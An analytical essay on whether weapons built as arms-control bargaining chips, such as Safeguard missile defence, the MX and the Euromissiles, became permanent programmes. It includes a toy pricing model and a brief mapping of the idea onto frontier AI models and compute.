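# Do Capabilities Built as Bargaining Leverage Become Permanent Programmes? Arms Control Precedents and Artificial Intelligence

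## What a bargaining chip is, and what it means for one to persist

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a capability that a government funds or defends at least partly because it could be traded for a concession. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over nuclear weapons from the late 1960s until the Soviet collapse in 1991, and American administrations often told Congress that their negotiators needed new missiles and defences to trade. Critics replied that the United States seldom made these trades and kept the weapons instead. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where a powerful model, a large computing cluster or a research lead might also serve as leverage in a negotiation.

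*The bargaining chip theory*, an opinion column published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1982, states the critics' claim bluntly. Its writer claimed no authority beyond having been involved in such negotiations. The column argues that during a decade of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), supporters had at one time or another called virtually every new strategic weapon a bargaining chip. Strategic weapons are, roughly, those with the range to reach the other superpower's homeland. According to the column, the United States went on to deploy all of them in quantity except missile defence. Cruise missiles had also once been bargaining chips, and by 1982 the Pentagon planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range ones.

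This is puzzling, because at least some weapons built to be traded away should end up being traded. Perhaps governments tend to become unwilling to give up weapons they built as leverage. Or perhaps most of these weapons were never meant as leverage, and their supporters called them bargaining chips to get them through Congress. The column does not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. In the first case, governments need some way to keep the weapons tradeable. In the second, legislators need better evidence of what they are paying for.

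The column was also part of a budget fight. A new round of negotiations, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), had opened on 29 June 1982 (Wrenn, 1982, *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*). Congress was arguing over the MX, a large new missile that the Reagan administration called the Peacekeeper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* recorded a House vote of 245 to 176 to deny the $988 million for its production. The columnist wanted that money refused and offered a few examples but no count of programmes, so "virtually every" is best treated as a hypothesis from an informed opponent.

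Eugene McCarthy, a former Democratic senator, went further in a 1985 Christian Science Monitor article, *Chips to warheads*, arguing that a chip generally becomes a permanent part of its owner's arsenal whether the arms conference succeeds or fails. His examples included cruise missiles, and he mentioned that Belgium had agreed to host some. Two years later the United States signed a treaty that required it to destroy its ground-launched cruise missiles, so whether a chip seems to have persisted depends on when one looks.

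### The weapons and the treaties

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that leaves the atmosphere and delivers its warhead to a target more than 5,500 kilometres away. One missile can also carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target; these are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies to its target, and an observer cannot reliably tell its range or warhead type from the outside. Missile defence, which appears as ABM (anti-ballistic missile) in documents of the period, uses radars and interceptor rockets to destroy incoming warheads.

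A limit on one of these weapons changes the value of the others. The MX was to carry ten warheads, while the older Minuteman III carried three. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't let `star wars' infatuation prevent sound arms accord* recalled that the MX was designed to carry more so that it could better overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. That reason became much weaker once a treaty had kept such defences small.

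The table lists the main agreements. Most of the terms come from *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020), a sceptical review of the whole record by a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service. The terms of the SALT missile agreements come from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defence: two sites a side, with up to 100 interceptor launchers each, and no defence of the whole national territory. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. |
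| 1972 | SALT I: Interim Agreement | Long-range missiles: a freeze at existing levels through 1977, with room for some types to grow to a ceiling. |
| 1979 | SALT II | Ceilings on the missiles and bombers that carry strategic nuclear weapons. |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | A ban on all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | 6,000 warheads a side, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. |
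| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads a side, and no ICBMs with multiple warheads. |

Two of these never took legal effect. The Senate did not ratify SALT II, though both sides nominally kept to its terms until Reagan announced in 1986 that he would exceed them. Keeny (1986), in *Arms Control Chances Slim and Fading Fast*, called that decision a repudiation. Russia abandoned START II in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. So a weapon that a negotiator has traded away in a signed treaty may still be deployed ten years later. The limits also had gaps. SALT I counted missiles but not warheads, and McCarthy complained that multiple warheads had made the agreed numbers all but irrelevant.

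### Chip, hedge, or a weapon wanted for itself

Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, warned that "bargaining chip" was a loose label. He applied it to developing, deploying or keeping forces in order to have something to negotiate with, so it covers existing forces as well as new ones. For example, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger opposed bringing American troops home from Europe, arguing that a unilateral withdrawal would leave the Soviet bloc with no reason to negotiate a mutual one. Hayes objected that this shifted the debate away from whether the troops were useful in Europe.

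A hedge is a capability that a government keeps in case talks fail or the other side cheats, with no intention of trading it. In 1982, for example, Reagan told Congress that research on missile defence would continue as "a hedge against Soviet breakout of the ABM Treaty" and that he had no current plan to deploy a system. Breakout is a rapid return to a forbidden capability by a party that has kept the means to rebuild it. Other weapons don't need to be justified as chips or hedges, because their sponsors think the country is safer with them. Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, who had led the American side at SALT, made this point against the MX. They argued that a weapon the country needs for its security can be justified on those grounds, without the chip argument.

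One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine that the other side offers everything asked of it. Someone who regards the weapon as a chip accepts the offer and gives up the weapon. Someone who regards it as a hedge wants to keep at least the means of rebuilding it, since the other side might cheat later. Someone who wants the weapon for its own sake turns the offer down.

Programmes seldom have one motive, because governments are made up of many people. As defence secretary, James Schlesinger described strategic research programmes in the same annual report as hedges against the outcome of SALT II and as something to trade in arms control talks. NZPA's *MX an N-bargaining chip?* reported a similar split over the MX missile in November 1982. Some officials had called it a chip for the Geneva talks, while others said that the United States would deploy it even with an agreement and would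 negotiate only over the number. Agencies have also disagreed about whether a chip would help. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the air force wanted to develop an American system first, as a chip, while other agencies argued that further development would block any chance of a limit, according to an article in the files of the Reagan Library.

Governments can also pursue both aims openly. In a dual-track approach, a government builds a capability and at the same time offers to limit or cancel it by agreement. The name comes from NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new American missiles in Europe while seeking limits on Soviet ones.

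Whether a chip persists also depends on what its owner demands in return. If the owner demands more than the other side will ever concede, the weapon stays, just as it would if nobody had offered it. In a press clipping from the Reagan Library (2024), Senator Sam Nunn took an administration letter as proof that the MX was a chip after all, and added that "the only question is the price." Senator Charles Percy described the demand as the dismantling of 850 heavy Soviet ICBMs. Reagan was then seeking about 100 MX missiles, according to his letter to senators, described in *The Logic of Nuclear Escalation*. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed the missile, mocked it as "a non-negotiable bargaining chip".

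Claims about motive therefore need documentary evidence. According to Woolf, defenders of weapons spending tend to start from a successful treaty, look back for earlier spending, and credit that spending with the treaty. Critics can make the opposite mistake, starting from a deployed weapon and concluding that nobody meant to trade it. Better evidence would be a proposal made in negotiations, a dated statement of what the government would accept in return, or a plan for winding the programme down. Woolf applied a test of this kind to the MX and found no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it.

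A further difficulty is that people want different things from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limits on the weapons that most reward striking first) and advantage (limits that constrain a dangerous rival more than oneself). One treaty can serve all three. Historians still argue over which aim drove American policy in the 1970s, and *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reports that recent scholars see far more competition in SALT than the stability view implies. Someone who wanted disarmament would see a kept weapon as a failure, while someone who wanted advantage may see it as the best result available if the rival accepted limits. The four outcomes below therefore describe what happened to a capability, not whether the result was good.

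### What can persist, and how it can end

A capability has three layers, and one can survive after another disappears. The item is the weapon itself, the programme is the organisation and budget that make it, and know-how is the knowledge of how to make it, held by engineers and recorded in drawings and test data. For example, the United States closed its only ABM site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, in the mid-1970s after a brief period of operation. Yet in 1982 Reagan was still arguing for missile defence research, partly to keep the "technical competence to evaluate Soviet ABM developments".

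Treaties affect some of these layers more than others. START I limited items, namely warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The INF Treaty also banned production and testing, and placed permanent monitors at one missile assembly plant in each country. No agreement in the table removed anyone's knowledge.

Applying the layers to AI requires three more terms. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to produce a model. Model weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights are the item, the laboratory with its computing cluster and budget is the programme, and the know-how is the staff's knowledge of how to train such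 a model.

By the time talks are over, one of four things has usually happened to the item:

- *Cancelled before deployment.* At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 the United States gave up a large warship-building programme, though Hayes notes that Congress was unlikely to have funded it at anything like the original level.
- *Removed after deployment.* Under the INF Treaty the United States destroyed 846 missiles, including ones it had already stationed in Europe.
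- *Limited but kept.* The ABM Treaty left each side a small missile defence, and the Soviet one around Moscow was still operating when Woolf wrote in 2020.
- *Kept in full.* SALT I put no limit on multiple warheads, which the United States tested and began to deploy while the talks were going on.

These categories describe results, not causes. The MX began as a plan for 200 missiles in a basing system that could survive an attack and shrank to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos. Zwart (2012) attributes this to rivalry between the military services, competition for money, domestic politics and the fight in Congress, along with arms control. A programme can shrink because Congress cut it, without being traded for anything. The MX's category also depends on the date. In 1991 no treaty restrained it, including START I. In 1993 the United States agreed to eliminate it under START II, but by then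 the Pentagon had largely lost interest in the missile.

### Evidence of entrenchment

A programme is entrenched when it continues on other grounds after the negotiation that justified it has succeeded, failed or otherwise ended. This definition excludes a weapon that survives because talks are still under way, a declared hedge that grows no larger than hedging requires, and a weapon that its sponsors always wanted for its own sake.

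One sign of entrenchment is a new official rationale, but only if it replaces the negotiating one after the talks have ended. Rationales can also change towards negotiation. Before there was any treaty, American missile defence was justified first as protection for the whole country from Soviet attack, then for cities from Chinese missiles, then for American missile and bomber bases. The chip argument became prominent in 1970, as Congress debated whether to stop deployment. The chip argument for the MX also partly replaced an earlier one, and a House member quoted in the 1982 column called it "the only decent argument the administration has". The missile's supporters had wanted it in a form that could survive an attack. When no basing scheme won acceptance, a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended in 1983 that the MX go into vulnerable silos, and justified this in part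 by its value as a chip.

Continued funding after the talks is easy to observe but can be hard to interpret. Ten years after the ABM Treaty, the United States was still paying for missile defence research. That is equally consistent with an entrenched programme and with a hedge, which is how Reagan described it. The size and content of the budget help distinguish the two. A hedge can stay at the research stage, and its sponsors should be able to say under what conditions they would end it. Spending on production and deployment is harder to explain as a hedge.

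A successor system is stronger evidence of persistence, because a government that designs a replacement is planning to keep the capability for decades. START II would have eliminated the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet ICBM, but the treaty never took effect. Russia kept the missile and by 2020 was preparing to replace it with the Sarmat, a new ten-warhead ICBM. Even a successor proves little about bargaining chips unless someone had seriously offered to trade away the original.

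## Why a capability must look permanent to be worth trading

An offer to trade away a weapon works only if the rival believes the weapon will otherwise be built. Nobody makes a concession to stop a programme that is likely to end on its own. Yet the builder must also be willing to stop, or the rival gains nothing by conceding. Woolf treats this as close to a contradiction, because one weapon cannot be both proof of a country's commitment and something the country is ready to give up.

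For a weapon to work as a bargaining chip, the rival has to believe that the builder will finish it without a deal and stop with one. These beliefs are compatible, but evidence for both at once is hard to find. Money spent, tests completed and speeches about why the country needs the weapon all suggest that the government will finish it, but also that it would refuse to trade it away. A thin majority in the legislature suggests that the government might trade it, but also that the rival could get the same result by waiting, without giving anything up. Woolf thinks Soviet leaders may have discounted the value of American missile defence as a bargaining chip after the Senate came within one vote of cutting off its funds in 1969.

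Even calling a weapon a bargaining chip can reduce its value in negotiations. In a 1982 column in The Christian Science Monitor, a former negotiator called the description "the surest sign of a weapon system in trouble". If he was right, a government that defends a weapon as a chip reveals that its other arguments for the weapon have failed, and Soviet diplomats could read those defences in American newspapers.

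According to Hayes, negotiators press on with research and testing of a new weapon and argue in public that the country needs it. When a weapon is obsolete, they stubbornly defend its usefulness and find it a new purpose if the old one has gone. Any hesitation reduces the weapon's value as a bargaining chip, so work on it has to continue, and as it does, it gains supporters who want it to go on.

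Some of this is bluff, as in any bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deception about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income, from purely tactical deception. A government can bluff about how well a missile works or how hard it would be to give up. But its own legislators and voters also hear the bluff, and officials who have spent years saying that the country is unsafe without a missile will find it awkward to announce that the country can do without it.

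### A model of the price

A toy model illustrates how these pressures change over the life of a programme. Its numbers are invented.

Suppose that the finished system is worth V to the builder, that c is the cost still to be paid, and that cancelling carries a political cost P. Finishing is then worth V − c. Cancelling in return for a concession worth X is worth X − P. So the builder trades only if the concession is worth at least

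V − c + P

The rival thinks there is a chance p that the builder will finish without a deal, and it would then suffer harm H. The most it will offer is

p × H

Suppose V is 10 and H is 12. The rival would then gain more from stopping the system than the builder would lose, so a deal ought to be possible. For a deployed system, c is the future upkeep the builder would save by scrapping it.

| Stage | c | P | p | Builder needs at least | Rival offers at most | Deal possible? |
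|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Midway | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 9 | 8.4 | No |
| Deployed, with strong support | 1 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 12 | No |
| Deployed, but unpopular | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Yes |

Between the early and midway stages, the rival's best offer more than doubles, from 3.6 to 8.4, but the builder's own minimum rises by 7, so a deal is no longer possible. The builder's negotiators, seeing the offer improve, could reasonably conclude that waiting is working.

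Most of that rise comes from the fall in c. The weapon is worth 10 throughout, but the builder must still pay 8 to get it early on, and only 2 midway. The builder's price goes up because finishing costs less, even though the builder ignores past spending. Reluctance to cancel a half-built project therefore need not come from the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on because of money already spent, though people often attribute it to that.

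Whether a trade is possible also depends on the political cost, P. With P at zero, the midway builder would need only 8 and the rival would offer up to 8.4, so they could make a deal. For the deployed system, a deal becomes impossible once P exceeds 3. Deployment alone therefore doesn't determine whether a capability can be traded, and a deployed system with few political supporters can be easier to trade than a half-built one with many. Revenue from customers, if the capability earned any, would raise V and therefore the builder's minimum.

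The midway result depends on the formula's assumption that the builder is sure it can finish. If the builder instead shares the rival's doubt, and a programme that fails on its own brings no further spending or political cost, carrying on is worth only 0.7 × 8, or 5.6. Adding the political cost of 1 gives a minimum of 6.6, well below the rival's 8.4. A government that privately doubts its own programme should therefore be keen to sell, but it can't admit the doubt without lowering p and, with it, the offer.

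Instead of making concessions, the rival can build a matching system or a countermeasure. Suppose this would cost 9 and remove the harm completely. The rival will then never offer more than 9, so the last deal in the table is no longer possible, because the builder of the unpopular system needs 10. Woolf points out that the weaker side usually has other ways to improve its position besides arms control, and that the Soviet Union expanded some of its forces while agreeing to limit others. After Russia abandoned START II, it began several programmes to make sure that its missiles could get through American defences, without conceding anything to Washington.

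### Rivals who think they can win

Whether the rival makes concessions or builds its own capability depends largely on what it expects building to achieve. David Cooper, who once directed strategic arms control policy at the Pentagon, bases a general theory of leverage on this in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (2025). He argues that rivals agree to limits only when the terms are roughly even and each side believes that superiority is out of reach. Any nuclear power would rather win the race than settle for the stalemate that a balanced treaty offers.

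On this view, asking for talks can be counterproductive. Cooper compares it to telling a buyer's agent that you are desperate to sell your house. For more than a decade, he says, the United States replaced ageing nuclear weapons roughly like for like and kept proposing negotiations, while Russia and China built up their forces. A Chinese embassy spokesman said in 2023 that China's arsenal was still far from level with those of the United States and Russia, and that the time for talks had not come. Cooper reads this as a promise to consider talking once China has caught up.

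His remedy is a dual-track approach in which the United States arms "from behind". It would build mainly where it trails, as cheaply as it can, while proposing a treaty with equal limits for all three countries. It would start small, by adding 25 to 50 nuclear weapons to its existing long-range missiles.

With this version of leverage, no particular missile has to be both credible and expendable if the rival is worried about the builder's general ability to keep up. That makes Woolf's near-contradiction much less of a problem. However, some of the new weapons may stay as part of the balance recorded in the treaty. A government that follows Cooper's advice could get its treaty and still end up with more kinds of weapon than it started with.

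Cooper calls the Cold War evidence for his theory circumstantial but compelling. Woolf has general doubts about crediting treaties to earlier spending, and START II is a further argument for her side. Russia accepted the treaty's terms because it was weak, and left after NATO's expansion, the Kosovo war and American missile defence had repeatedly reminded it of that weakness. This is evidence against bargaining for dominance, but much weaker evidence against Cooper's position, since he wants a balance that both sides would have reason to keep.

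### How Washington and Moscow swapped sides on a freeze

A nuclear freeze is an agreement by both sides to stop adding to or improving their forces. It appears to treat both sides equally, so it is a useful test of whether a government's attitude depends on its position in the arms race.

In 1964 the United States formally proposed a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear vehicles. The Soviet Union refused, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, because the freeze would have locked it into inferiority. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence. The United States then had a decisive lead in nuclear weapons, though the Soviet Union was closing the gap, and Washington thought the Soviets were ahead in missile defence. By Cooper's account, the offer would have preserved the American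 lead in nuclear weapons while removing the Soviet advantage in missile defence. Moscow rejected it and proposed cuts to equal, lower levels, with missile defence left out. Johnson's administration rejected that proposal because the United States would have had to cut more, and Soviet defences would have worked better against a smaller American force.

Five years later Moscow did accept a partial freeze, in the SALT I Interim Agreement. By then it had built many of the missiles that Johnson had wanted to stop it from building. Hayes doubted that even the freeze was much of a sacrifice, since the Soviet Union appeared to want to test a new generation of missiles more than to deploy more of the old ones.

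By the early 1980s the two governments had swapped positions on a freeze. A popular movement in the United States was demanding one, and in March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution in support. Ronald Reagan opposed it, saying that a freeze would be dangerous because the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". He preferred a rival resolution under which the freeze would come only after cuts to equal, lower levels. In May Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze on strategic weapons as soon as talks began. The Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against. The two governments had also swapped positions on missile defence, with Washington now trying to keep it out of the talks and Moscow insisting on limits.

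The model helps explain why Moscow and Washington saw a freeze so differently. Critics of the freeze said that the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of ICBM in the previous ten years, while the United States had deployed none. The American responses, including the MX, two bombers and a new submarine missile, were mostly unfinished. A freeze would have let Moscow keep weapons it had already paid for and made Washington abandon weapons it was still building. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that even a limit that is the same for both sides can be a way to seek advantage.

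The Soviet offers are weaker evidence than the refusals. In March 1982 Brezhnev announced a halt to the deployment of medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. Reagan dismissed this as propaganda that would leave Moscow free to go on building, according to NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*. He may have been wrong about the motive, but a government risks nothing by making an offer that the other side is certain to reject, so the offer is little evidence of what Moscow would have signed. Refusing a freeze did carry a political risk, at least for Reagan. An April 1982 poll found 74 percent of Americans in favour of a bilateral, verifiable freeze, and a freeze resolution failed in the House that August by only two votes.

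Cooper admits that his account leaves out domestic politics, and this matters because Americans disagreed about who was ahead. The Congressional Research Service (1982) found that the basic difference between the two Senate resolutions was how their supporters saw the strategic balance. Those who wanted an immediate freeze thought the two sides were roughly equal. They pointed out that the United States had more strategic warheads, many more long-range bombers and a lead in cruise missiles. The administration pointed to the larger Soviet land-based missiles. The Texas Observer (1982) said Reagan would have difficulty justifying a claim of Soviet strategic superiority.

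This fits Cooper's claim that attitudes to arms control follow the perceived balance. But the influence could also run the other way, because someone who already wanted the new missiles had a good reason to find a Soviet lead.

### Can arming from behind end a race?

Hayes argued in 1974 that American policy was defeating itself, because the United States wanted reductions while insisting on equal forces and building bargaining chips. He objected to combining the demand for equality with the building of chips. He saw no harm in equality alone, since equal forces can be small, and he accepted that chips had sometimes worked.

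Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and the United States starts building 200 more as a bargaining chip. If the Soviet Union scraps 200 of its own to stop them, it loses equality, with 800 missiles against 1,000. So it starts building 200 new missiles instead. At best, the negotiators then cancel one set of new missiles against the other, and the original 2,000 remain. If the talks fail, or the treaty leaves out one of the programmes, as SALT I left out multiple warheads, both arsenals grow. Hayes thought that governments were already trading chips for chips. In 1974 each superpower gave up the right to a second missile defence site that neither planned to build.

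He went too far in concluding that the combination was enough to prevent arms reductions altogether. The INF Treaty and START I both cut existing weapons to equal levels after Washington had spent years building new ones and calling them leverage.

Cooper's reply explains how that could happen. The argument assumes that the two sides start level, but suppose the Soviet Union has 1,200 missiles and the United States has 1,000, with 200 more on the way. The Soviet Union can then scrap 200 missiles in exchange for the United States cancelling its additional 200, which leaves both with 1,000. The side that is behind can offer to stop catching up, and its rival can give up existing weapons in return without falling below equality.

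For this to work, the two sides must broadly agree about who is behind, and the freeze debate showed how hard that can be. The United States trailed in large land-based missiles and led in bombers and cruise missiles, so each government could find a category in which it needed to catch up. The history is also awkward for Cooper because the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was itself arming from behind. By his own account, it continued past balance to a growing advantage, and the United States responded with its own build-up in the following years, a pattern that looks very much like an arms race from the outside.

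Much therefore depends on the builder stopping at rough parity, and on the rival believing that it will. Cooper expects supporters of arms control to suspect that hawks will use the promise of talks to fund weapons and never seriously negotiate. He wants the treaty proposals settled and announced before the new weapons, or alongside them. That would make a false promise easier to spot, but it wouldn't prevent the problem in the model, where a builder that began in good faith finds halfway through that finishing is worth more than any offer.

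Balancing arsenals is even harder with three nuclear powers. Any American increase meant to close a gap with Russia also widens the American lead over China. Daryl Kimball, an arms control advocate, has warned that this would tempt China to build faster. Cooper answers that China may already be building about as fast as it can, and that it might prefer a treaty to a race if the American arsenal it is trying to match keeps growing. That may be true, but the Soviet Union chose to keep building in 1967 despite a decisive American lead.

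Hayes preferred to abandon bargaining chips. He suggested that the United States could instead announce modest cuts, such as setting a timetable for withdrawing some forces from Europe or retiring its B-52 bombers without replacing them, and publicly challenge the other side to match them. He also thought the country could tolerate some inequality in arms, as the Nixon administration had suggested when it spoke of "sufficiency". Brezhnev's missile halt in March 1982 was roughly this kind of gesture, and it failed, but it was a poor test of the idea because it removed no missiles and came from the side that already had more of them in Europe.

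## Programmes that were traded away: missile defence, the Euromissiles and binary chemical weapons

The United States has traded away bargaining chips at least three times. It accepted tight limits on missile defence in 1972, destroyed its medium-range missiles in Europe after 1987, and stopped making binary chemical weapons in 1990. American officials had defended each weapon partly as leverage, and the Soviet Union took on similar obligations each time. However, Congress made some of the cuts without getting anything in return, and medium-range missiles have since come back.

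### Missile defence

After Moscow rejected mutual limits in 1967, the Johnson administration went ahead with Sentinel, a light defence of American cities. It used two nuclear-armed interceptors: the long-range Spartan, which would attack incoming warheads in space, and the very fast, short-range Sprint, which would attack any that reached the atmosphere. In 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved it to missile and bomber bases. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes plans for up to twelve sites, with the later ones also covering populated areas.

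Accounts differ on whether Nixon wanted Safeguard for defence or as something to trade. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon's SALT negotiator Paul Nitze, says the system was ostensibly for defence but mainly for leverage. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* says Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, at first wanted a system that could stop an accidental launch or a small attack. Nitze believed in missile defence, also thought it would make a good bargaining chip, and lobbied Congress to pay for it.

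The Senate nearly stopped the programme on 6 August 1969. An amendment from Margaret Chase Smith would have cut off money for Safeguard but not for research on other missile defences. *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, in Voteview's roll-call database, gives the result as 50 to 50. Woolf gives 50 to 51 because she counts the vice-president, Spiro Agnew. The amendment would have failed on a tie without Agnew's vote, but it would have passed if one opposing senator had changed sides. On the same day, a proposal to allow research and bar deployment lost by 49 to 51, according to Voteview. Edmund Muskie had supported that proposal in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, arguing that an effective defence might still be possible and that the country would regret deploying one too early.

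A year later the administration asked for money to expand the system, and opponents again proposed funding only research. Supporters replied that without a commitment to deploy, the United States would have nothing to trade for limits on Soviet defences. Senator Robert Dole called missile defence "a bargaining chip of the greatest importance" and thought the request itself was useful because it showed Moscow that Nixon would take political risks for the system. On 12 August 1970 an amendment to strike out $322.2 million for additional sites failed 47 to 52, according to Voteview.

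Officials who dealt with the talks were less confident. The State Department expected another step on Safeguard to improve the American bargaining position "somewhat". In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, warned Nixon that another big fight in Congress could harm SALT whether the administration won or lost.

The White House privately doubted that it could ever build the whole system. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit that May, Kissinger's office conceded that Congress would not have approved all of Safeguard "under any circumstances". Even a four-site version had tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Garrity and Mahan found in the White House recordings that Nixon had insisted his staff quash any story that he or his officials doubted the programme. He also asked leading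 senators not to undercut him by opposing it. Much like the doubtful builder in the model above, he wanted to trade the programme away but could not say why.

In return, Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to stop expanding its missile force. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. Kissinger would not separate the two. On 9 January 1971 he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington would accept a missile defence agreement if the Soviet Union stopped starting new ICBMs while the two sides negotiated over offensive weapons. Dobrynin confirmed in February that his government agreed in principle, though it still preferred a deal on defences alone.

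Safeguard was supposed to secure the freeze on offensive missiles, but it is hard to say how valuable that freeze was. Kissinger's office acknowledged in its briefing notes that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway. The notes also show that Moscow could keep adding missile submarines, up to 62 modern boats against 41 American ones. However, the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and the agreement did not limit its multiple warheads.

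The ABM Treaty reduced Safeguard from as many as twelve sites to two, one of which had to protect the capital. Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the defence of missiles was worthless and the defence of Washington useless. It answered that Safeguard would have stayed small anyway, while the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive system without a treaty. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and confined testing to agreed sites, so it limited the wider missile defence programme as well as Safeguard itself.

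Work on a second missile-field site, in Montana, stopped in May 1972. It was then about 19 months behind the North Dakota site, according to the private history site nuclearabms.info. Work on the Washington site never began. The administration quietly dropped it amid opposition from Congress and the public, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The United States therefore gave up nothing in the 1974 cut to one site.

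Sources disagree about when the North Dakota site operated. Woolf says it operated briefly in 1974, but army records give later dates. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, dates limited operation from April 1975 and full operation from 28 September, while the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) dates full operation from 1 October. The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024) notes that the site had at least a limited defensive mission from 1 April 1975 to 10 February 1976, correcting a popular story that it worked for only one day before the House moved to close it on 2 October. The site therefore operated for about ten months, including a little over four at full strength. It had 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints, the hundred interceptors that the treaty allowed.

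No treaty required the United States to close this site. James Schlesinger had told the army in 1973 to plan for reduced operations, and both houses of Congress voted in November 1975 to end the mission. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* quotes a critic who called this the "unilateral scrapping" of a system the country had already paid for. It also quotes a 1969 forecast that arms talks would probably slow deployment without halting it, which was too pessimistic about the chances of giving the system up.

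Nitze had feared that once the two sides signed an interim deal, Congress might stop paying for the rest of Safeguard, and Moscow would then have no reason to reduce its heavy missiles in later talks. The United States did give up part of Safeguard without getting anything in return. The treaty presumably made that easier, because a single site with a hundred interceptors could do little against the Soviet missile force.

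The army removed the interceptors from North Dakota but kept the site's largest radar and adapted it for early warning, for which it is still used. The research programme also survived. The 1972 briefing notes had promised continued work on "hard-site" defence, meaning short-range interceptors around missile silos, and presented the treaty as a way to gain time for it. In its summary for the 1975 fiscal year, the U.S. Army Center of Military History reported significant progress across the wider programme and 54 Safeguard tests in the Pacific. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative greatly expanded this research after 1983. The United States left the treaty in June 2002 and installed the first interceptor of a new system in an Alaskan silo about two years later. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, never gave up the system deployed around Moscow.

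### The Euromissiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any NATO country in Europe but not the United States. NATO had fewer conventional forces than the Warsaw Pact and relied on the threat to use short-range nuclear weapons if it was losing a war. According to Cooper, the SS-20 weakened that threat because the Soviet Union could answer a battlefield strike by hitting Western Europe, and the United States would then have only its long-range forces to reply with. Using those would invite an attack on American cities, and West Germans in particular wondered whether an American president would take that risk.

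On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 Gryphon ground-launched cruise missiles. NATO said it was delaying deployment until 1983 to leave time for a treaty limiting such missiles on both sides. The offer to trade them was therefore public from the first day, unlike the offer to trade Safeguard.

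At first, though, NATO offered to trade only some of the missiles. Woolf notes that NATO, in announcing the decision, said it needed new missiles even if Moscow limited the SS-20, because its existing weapons lacked the range and the United States was vulnerable to retaliation. The Carter administration proposed equal limits, which would have left some missiles on each side. The Soviet Union proposed a freeze on medium-range weapons in Europe, under which it would keep its SS-20s and NATO would deploy no new missiles.

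In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s and two older types of missile, an offer that became known as the zero option. Richard Perle, a noted hawk, was the Pentagon official behind the later worldwide version. Some insiders told Cooper they were convinced he proposed it because Moscow was sure to refuse. Two former Pentagon staff members instead attributed the worldwide terms to Japan's objection to an earlier plan that would have moved Soviet missiles from Europe to Asia. Even if Perle meant to wreck the talks, his proposal was on the public record with a date, and his government was stuck with it when Moscow accepted.

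An agreement seemed unlikely in 1983. The negotiators had discussed compromises for two years with little progress, and Moscow had encouraged the large protests in Western Europe against NATO's planned missiles. NATO began deploying them in November, on schedule, and the Soviet delegation walked out. In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed to start new talks on medium-range missiles, strategic weapons and space. The talks opened in Geneva on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

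Gorbachev made his concessions later, between October 1986 and June 1987. He first suggested removing all medium-range missiles from Europe and keeping some in Asia. He then offered to eliminate his shorter-range missiles as well, and finally proposed a worldwide ban on both classes. An American official who worked on the talks told Cooper, "We got far more than we ever expected."

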